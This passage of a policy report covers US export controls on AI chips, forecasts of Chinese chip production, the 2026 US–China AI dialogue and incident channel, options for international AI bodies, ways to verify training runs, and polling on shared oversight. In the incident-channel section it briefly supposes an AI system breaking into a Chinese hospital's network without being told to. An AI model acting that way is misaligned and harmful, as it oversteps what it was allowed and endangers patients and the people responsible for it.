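Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025, Chinese suppliers had 41%, according to figures in Chan's testimony. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects them to take almost 90% of the market for high-end chips this year. China is also planning a $295 billion network of data centres that would get at least 80% of its technology from Chinese suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

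Production is a better measure of progress than market share, because Chinese companies' share rises if Nvidia leaves the market, even if they make no more chips than before. Chinese production is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million this year, though many of them contain foreign parts.

The controls probably contributed to this growth. Chan thinks they led China's leaders to put self-sufficiency first and may speed up the country's chipmaking in the longer run. Chinese companies also have more reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips when they cannot count on getting Nvidia's. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls. The available figures do not show how much of the growth would have happened without the controls.

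The same American policy also slows Chinese chipmakers by denying them the best manufacturing machines. Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. Hindustan Times reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun to produce a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

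Epoch AI's forecast shows how these effects combine. It divides Nvidia's advantage over what Huawei could make with Chinese memory into two parts, the amount of usable memory and the compute that each company gets from it:

- **2026:** 73 times as much memory × 2.7 times as much compute per unit of memory = about 200 times as much compute.
- **2028:** 11 times as much memory × 9 times as much compute per unit of memory = about 100 times as much compute.

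China is therefore forecast to get much better at making memory, but Nvidia's chips are expected to improve so quickly that a very large gap remains. Even in an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. If the forecast is right, any boost the controls have given Chinese chipmaking is unlikely to cancel out their effect on supply this decade. It could do so later, especially if China learns to make its own advanced lithography machines.

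### What would change people's minds?

Supporters and critics of the controls draw opposite conclusions from the same gap. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire debated Sebastian Mallaby, a writer who backed the controls in 2022 but now doubts them. Mallaby regards DeepSeek's success in early 2025 as a blow to the policy. He thinks a lead of three to six months is so short that it may matter less than how quickly each country puts AI to use.

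McGuire never expected the controls to stop China from building a good model in 2025. Staying six months behind takes more chips with each new generation of models, so the controls should hurt China more over time. McGuire thinks a lead of 18 to 24 months would be too large for China to make up by adopting AI faster.

Both positions are hard to disprove now, because supporters can blame a small gap on loopholes and critics can dismiss a large one as temporary. Fairer tests will be possible over the next year. If American officials enforce the November rule and distillation falls sharply, but Chinese models stay about six months behind, it will be hard to argue that chips decide how good a country's models are. If the gap grows to a year or more, it will be harder for critics to call the controls futile.

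DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, in 2027, mainly on Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI, an earlier attempt to train a model on those chips failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help. If V5 is nearly as capable as the best American models, it would be the best evidence yet that China can develop advanced AI without Nvidia's chips.

These tests would show whether the controls slow China down, but not whether they slow it enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States needs and finding that nobody had a clear answer.

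## Do these fears help or hinder international agreements on AI?

Mutual fear has not stopped the United States and China from negotiating about AI, but it has kept the results modest. In 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on AI risks and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Neither has accepted a limit that would slow its own companies. American leaders don't want to give up their lead, the Chinese government resents the chip controls, and neither side has a reliable way to check what the other is doing.

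An agreement could leave authoritarian states out until they accept its terms, deal with the most powerful one directly, or admit them all from the start:

| Design | Members | Powers | Status in December 2026 | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Democracies, then other states that meet its standards | Share chips, deny them to adversaries, negotiate from a lead | A proposal | China may race harder instead of negotiating |
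| US–China agreement | The two leading AI powers | So far, only talks and an incident channel | Dialogue set up in September; no binding limits | Neither side can be sure that the other is complying |
| Body open to all | Any country | UN: reports and discussion. China's proposed organisation: coordination | UN bodies set up; progress of China's plan unclear | It cannot bind the United States, which rejects global governance of AI |

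### A coalition that negotiates from a lead

Amodei described this strategy in October 2024, before proposing a coalition of democracies in the June 2026 essay. Democracies would secure the chip supply, develop advanced AI faster than their adversaries and gain a military advantage. They would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported them. Amodei hopes that even hostile governments would eventually see that they could not win and would reach an agreement.

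The danger is that China might race harder or even attack after the coalition gets ahead but before they negotiate. China might also find the terms unacceptable. The Communist Party would be very unlikely to sign an agreement that it expected to end its rule, so the coalition would have to decide whether it wanted safety rules or political change.

American chip policy already does part of what the coalition would do, but it favours some authoritarian partners, such as the UAE, over some democracies. Governments cooperate on testing through a network of AI institutes, mostly from democracies, but the network has no power over chips or companies. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026).

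### Talks between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time. The September agreement has the clearest written record:

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed or announced | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Cooperation on "AI guardrails" | Unclear |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Almost identical wording from both governments |
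| Shenzhen, November | Closer cooperation on AI | A Chinese account of the meeting |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in major military decisions | None known; Trump and Bessent announced these afterwards |

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Wang (2026) calls the May agreement one of the few concrete results of the Beijing summit. A month later, it was still unclear how the two countries would carry it out.

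China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that negotiators discussed AI again shortly before the September summit. At the summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the agreement, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese government still wrote "AI".

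A channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even between rivals. Suppose an American company's AI system broke into a Chinese hospital's network without being told to. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack, and a quick message could explain that it was an accident. They would still have to believe the message. The published wording also does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

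The two governments also described the agreement's purpose differently. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Before the summit, Trump had said that AI should stay "exactly where it is", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. Afterwards he ruled out "putting on brakes".

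Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more ambitious in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether they have done so. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to chips.

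China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* points out that this account contained no binding agreement on AI. The White House did not publish its own account that day.

American officials made larger claims the next day. Trump told reporters that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that this agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks.

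Xi and President Biden made a narrower promise in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put that promise in writing. The new promise covers more, but it leaves a large gap. If a general personally launched an attack and then let machines choose every target, a person would still have been "involved".

### Bodies open to every country

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises evidence on AI, and an annual dialogue, where every member state can discuss it. Neither can inspect a company or punish a country. Both deal only with non-military AI, so the military fears that drive chip controls are outside their remit.

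Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its possible headquarters, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. The proposal emphasised coordinating rules and helping developing countries get AI, but it did not include an inspection system. It remains unclear how many countries have joined and what the organisation could require of them.

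The United States is the main obstacle to giving a universal body real power. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it refused to sign a declaration that 61 countries and blocs supported. China Focus reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Without the United States, such a body would have no authority over the companies with most of the world's advanced computing power.

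Including every government also means negotiating what "safety" means. Wang argues that the Chinese government counts ideological control and regime survival as part of AI safety. Chinese law requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A government could justify censorship by citing a global rule that required companies to stop AI from threatening "social stability".

Technical rules might be easier to agree on because they don't depend on a shared view of democracy. In March 2024, Chinese and foreign scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on five "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy itself without permission or help develop weapons. But the scientists could not commit their governments to these rules.

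The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, offers a precedent for including a feared state. Iran is a member, and IAEA inspectors worked there for decades. Their inspections did not settle doubts about Iran's intentions, but they gave other governments far more information than they would have had if Iran had stayed outside the agency. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes a proposal for a similar AI agency, which could keep a register of approved operators and inspect the sites where companies train models.

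### Do chip controls give leverage or destroy trust?

Withholding chips could give the United States leverage over China in two ways. Washington could offer to relax the controls if China accepted safety rules, or it could keep them in place until China was so far behind that it preferred rules binding both countries to racing. These strategies conflict because the first requires a willingness to sell chips that the second rules out.

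The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent for easing economic restrictions in exchange for limits on a technology. Years of sanctions helped persuade Iran, a religiously governed state, to accept limits on its nuclear programme and more inspections in return for relief. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was meeting its commitments, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then went far beyond the limits.

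A similar offer to China might not be worth much now. China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it is allowed to buy, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Permission to buy more would not be a strong incentive. Newer chips or chipmaking machines would be, but supporters of the controls least want to sell those. If the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on selling the best chips becomes law, the president will not be able to offer them in a negotiation unless Congress passes another law.

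Critics say the controls make any agreement harder because China sees them as an attempt to hold it back. Some evidence supports this. China used the first formal US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, partly to protest against American restrictions. After the new rule in November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the trade expert He Weiwen as saying that the United States must take concrete steps to undo the damage.

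Even so, the Shenzhen meeting went ahead, and Xi broke with nearly five decades of precedent to greet Trump at the airport. The economist Alicia García Herrero's explanation, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, is that Chinese officials blame the new controls on divisions within the American administration, and so want to stay close to Trump to prevent more.

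This supports neither side fully. The new rule did not wreck the talks, and the threat of further controls may even have made Xi more welcoming. But Xi apparently wanted to protect trade, and there is no sign that China accepted any limit on AI in return. China also has leverage, since American manufacturers need its rare earth minerals.

The Cold War also shows that a country can withhold technology from a rival and still make agreements with it. Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades, while the United States signed several arms treaties with it. Those treaties mostly limited weapons that both sides already had in large numbers. An AI agreement, however, would probably limit the use of chips, which China is already short of, so Chinese officials might see it as another way to keep their country behind.

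### Would China keep its promises?

In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer Chinese attacks on American companies over the following year, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement may have restrained China for a while, but the episode gives Washington a reason to distrust promises it cannot check.

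China's political system makes violations harder to expose. Wang gives the example of Lao Dongyan, a law professor who warned that a planned national online identity system would expand state control. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended Lao's account, and state media attacked the professor. An engineer who knew that a Chinese company was secretly breaking an international agreement would have good reason to keep quiet, and no independent campaign group or free press to turn to.

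The Chinese government's control over companies could also make an agreement easier to carry out. It can restrict an AI product quickly, and companies seldom resist in public. Its ability to enforce a rule is therefore less in doubt than whether it would choose to, or whether outsiders would find out if it didn't.

Personal contacts between researchers help a little. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held 12 rounds of talks since 2019 and produced a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. An inspector and a company need to agree on what a "frontier model" is before they can discuss whether someone has built one. But China Focus warns that many Chinese AI governance institutes are close to the state, so foreign colleagues cannot always tell independent analysis from official messaging.

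Chinese negotiators have reasons for distrust too. After the US government's reversals on chip sales, a Chinese official could reasonably doubt that any American concession would last beyond the term of the president who made it.

### How could anyone check?

In 1963, the difference between the American and Soviet positions on banning all nuclear tests came down to how many inspections a year each side would allow on its territory, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number. Instead, they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground.

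An AI agreement could also start with what outsiders can see. Training a frontier model takes a large building and a lot of electricity. Suppose a treaty required countries to declare every training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second and might average 40% of that during training:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (990 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 250 billion chip-seconds

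This is about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site that large.

Images taken from above could not show what a data centre's chips were doing, because a centre used to answer customers' questions looks much the same as one used to train a new model. Researchers have proposed that chips regularly save records of the model they are training. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether it gave the same result. But this would require access to the building and probably to company secrets, and a developer could still hide a run on chips that the inspectors did not know about.

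Smuggling makes such hidden chips a serious problem. Epoch AI's lowest estimate is that 290,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, enough for ten training runs of this size at once. The export controls made checking harder by pushing some purchases onto the black market, but they could also make it easier, because licence records and the tracking required by the proposed Chip Security Act would help inspectors find the chips.

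The promise about military decisions would be even harder to check, because nobody can tell from a satellite picture whether an officer approved an attack or a computer started it.

### Slowing down together

Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, urged Congress in November to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. Others, including Anthropic and its allies, would slow down only if China did too.

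Reliable inspections might be enough to make a joint slowdown possible if each government would slow down once it was sure the other was doing the same. If one would rather keep going even after the other had stopped, better inspections would not produce an agreement.

Trump seemed to take the second position in September. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he says China wants to stop American progress because the United States is ahead, and puts the lead at a year or more. Epoch AI's index shows Chinese models an average of seven months behind. If he overestimates the lead, he may see little need for an agreement.

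By November Trump was saying AI might be "too super". KJZZ calls the promise of guardrails a new move and notes that it followed growing technology outages in the United States, which led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. Fear of AI itself may therefore be helping the chances of an agreement more than fear of China is, although an election defeat and a trade truce may also have influenced Trump.

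The terms of a slowdown would also decide who gained from it. If the United States and China both stopped improving their models, the United States would keep its lead. If they agreed to the same cap on computing power for each model, China could catch up once both reached the cap. American officials would probably prefer the freeze and Chinese officials the cap. The chip controls make this conflict worse, because China would be accepting a limit on AI while the United States kept restricting its access to chips.

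### Would the public accept shared control?

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle analysed answers from 2,000 American adults whom the research organisation RAND surveyed in March and April 2025. Of these, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at least 6 out of 10, and 48% rated it 10. If China led the world in AI, 72% would rate their concern at 6 or higher.

The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public–private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above". Among those who named an institution, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. The researchers conclude that Americans can see AI as a national contest and still trust shared oversight.

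That conclusion needs care because the most popular single answer was "none of the above", so a majority of those with a preference could be a minority of the public. In a hypothetical example, if 30% of the sample had chosen "none of the above" and 55% of the rest had chosen a partnership, only about 39% of everyone would have supported a partnership (70% × 55%). A public–private partnership could also be entirely American. If supporters were equally divided between public–private and multinational partnerships, about 19% of the sample would have chosen the multinational one.

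The researchers count "none of the above" as no opinion, but some people may have meant it literally, because they trusted none of the institutions or did not want anyone to operate such systems.

Nor does the survey show that the people who feared China most preferred shared control. Sargent and colleagues estimated how concern about Chinese leadership affected people's choices, allowing for age, sex, income and their other views on AI. Converted into odds, their main results are:

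| Choice, compared with "none of the above" | Change in odds for each extra point of concern |
|---|---|
| US government | +14% |
| Private firms | +11% |
| Public–private partnership | +4%, not statistically significant |
| Multinational partnership | −4%, not statistically significant |

A person at 10 on the scale of concern therefore had nearly four times the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" as a similar person at 0. People who were more concerned about China were more likely to choose American control, but not clearly less likely to choose multinational control. People who thought monitoring was important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. RAND found that concern about China did not depend on how familiar people were with AI, so it may reflect the wider rivalry between the US and China more than the technology itself.

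*Governing Artificial Intelligence* tested support for international rules more directly. In December 2025 the polling company Dynata showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

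Across all seven countries, people chose international proposals about 3 percentage points more often than national ones. They cared much more about the purpose of the rules, choosing rules that put safety first 12 points more often than rules that put innovation first. Support for international rules was greater for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace.

The overall result hides differences between countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. This matters for a US–China agreement because people were least enthusiastic about international rules in the two countries that would have to accept the most important limits. Even the less popular kinds of proposal had some support, though, scoring above the middle of a seven-point scale on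 average.

The proposals did not name the countries that would take part. A German who chose international rules may have been thinking of the European Union and might not want to share a regulator with China or Iran.
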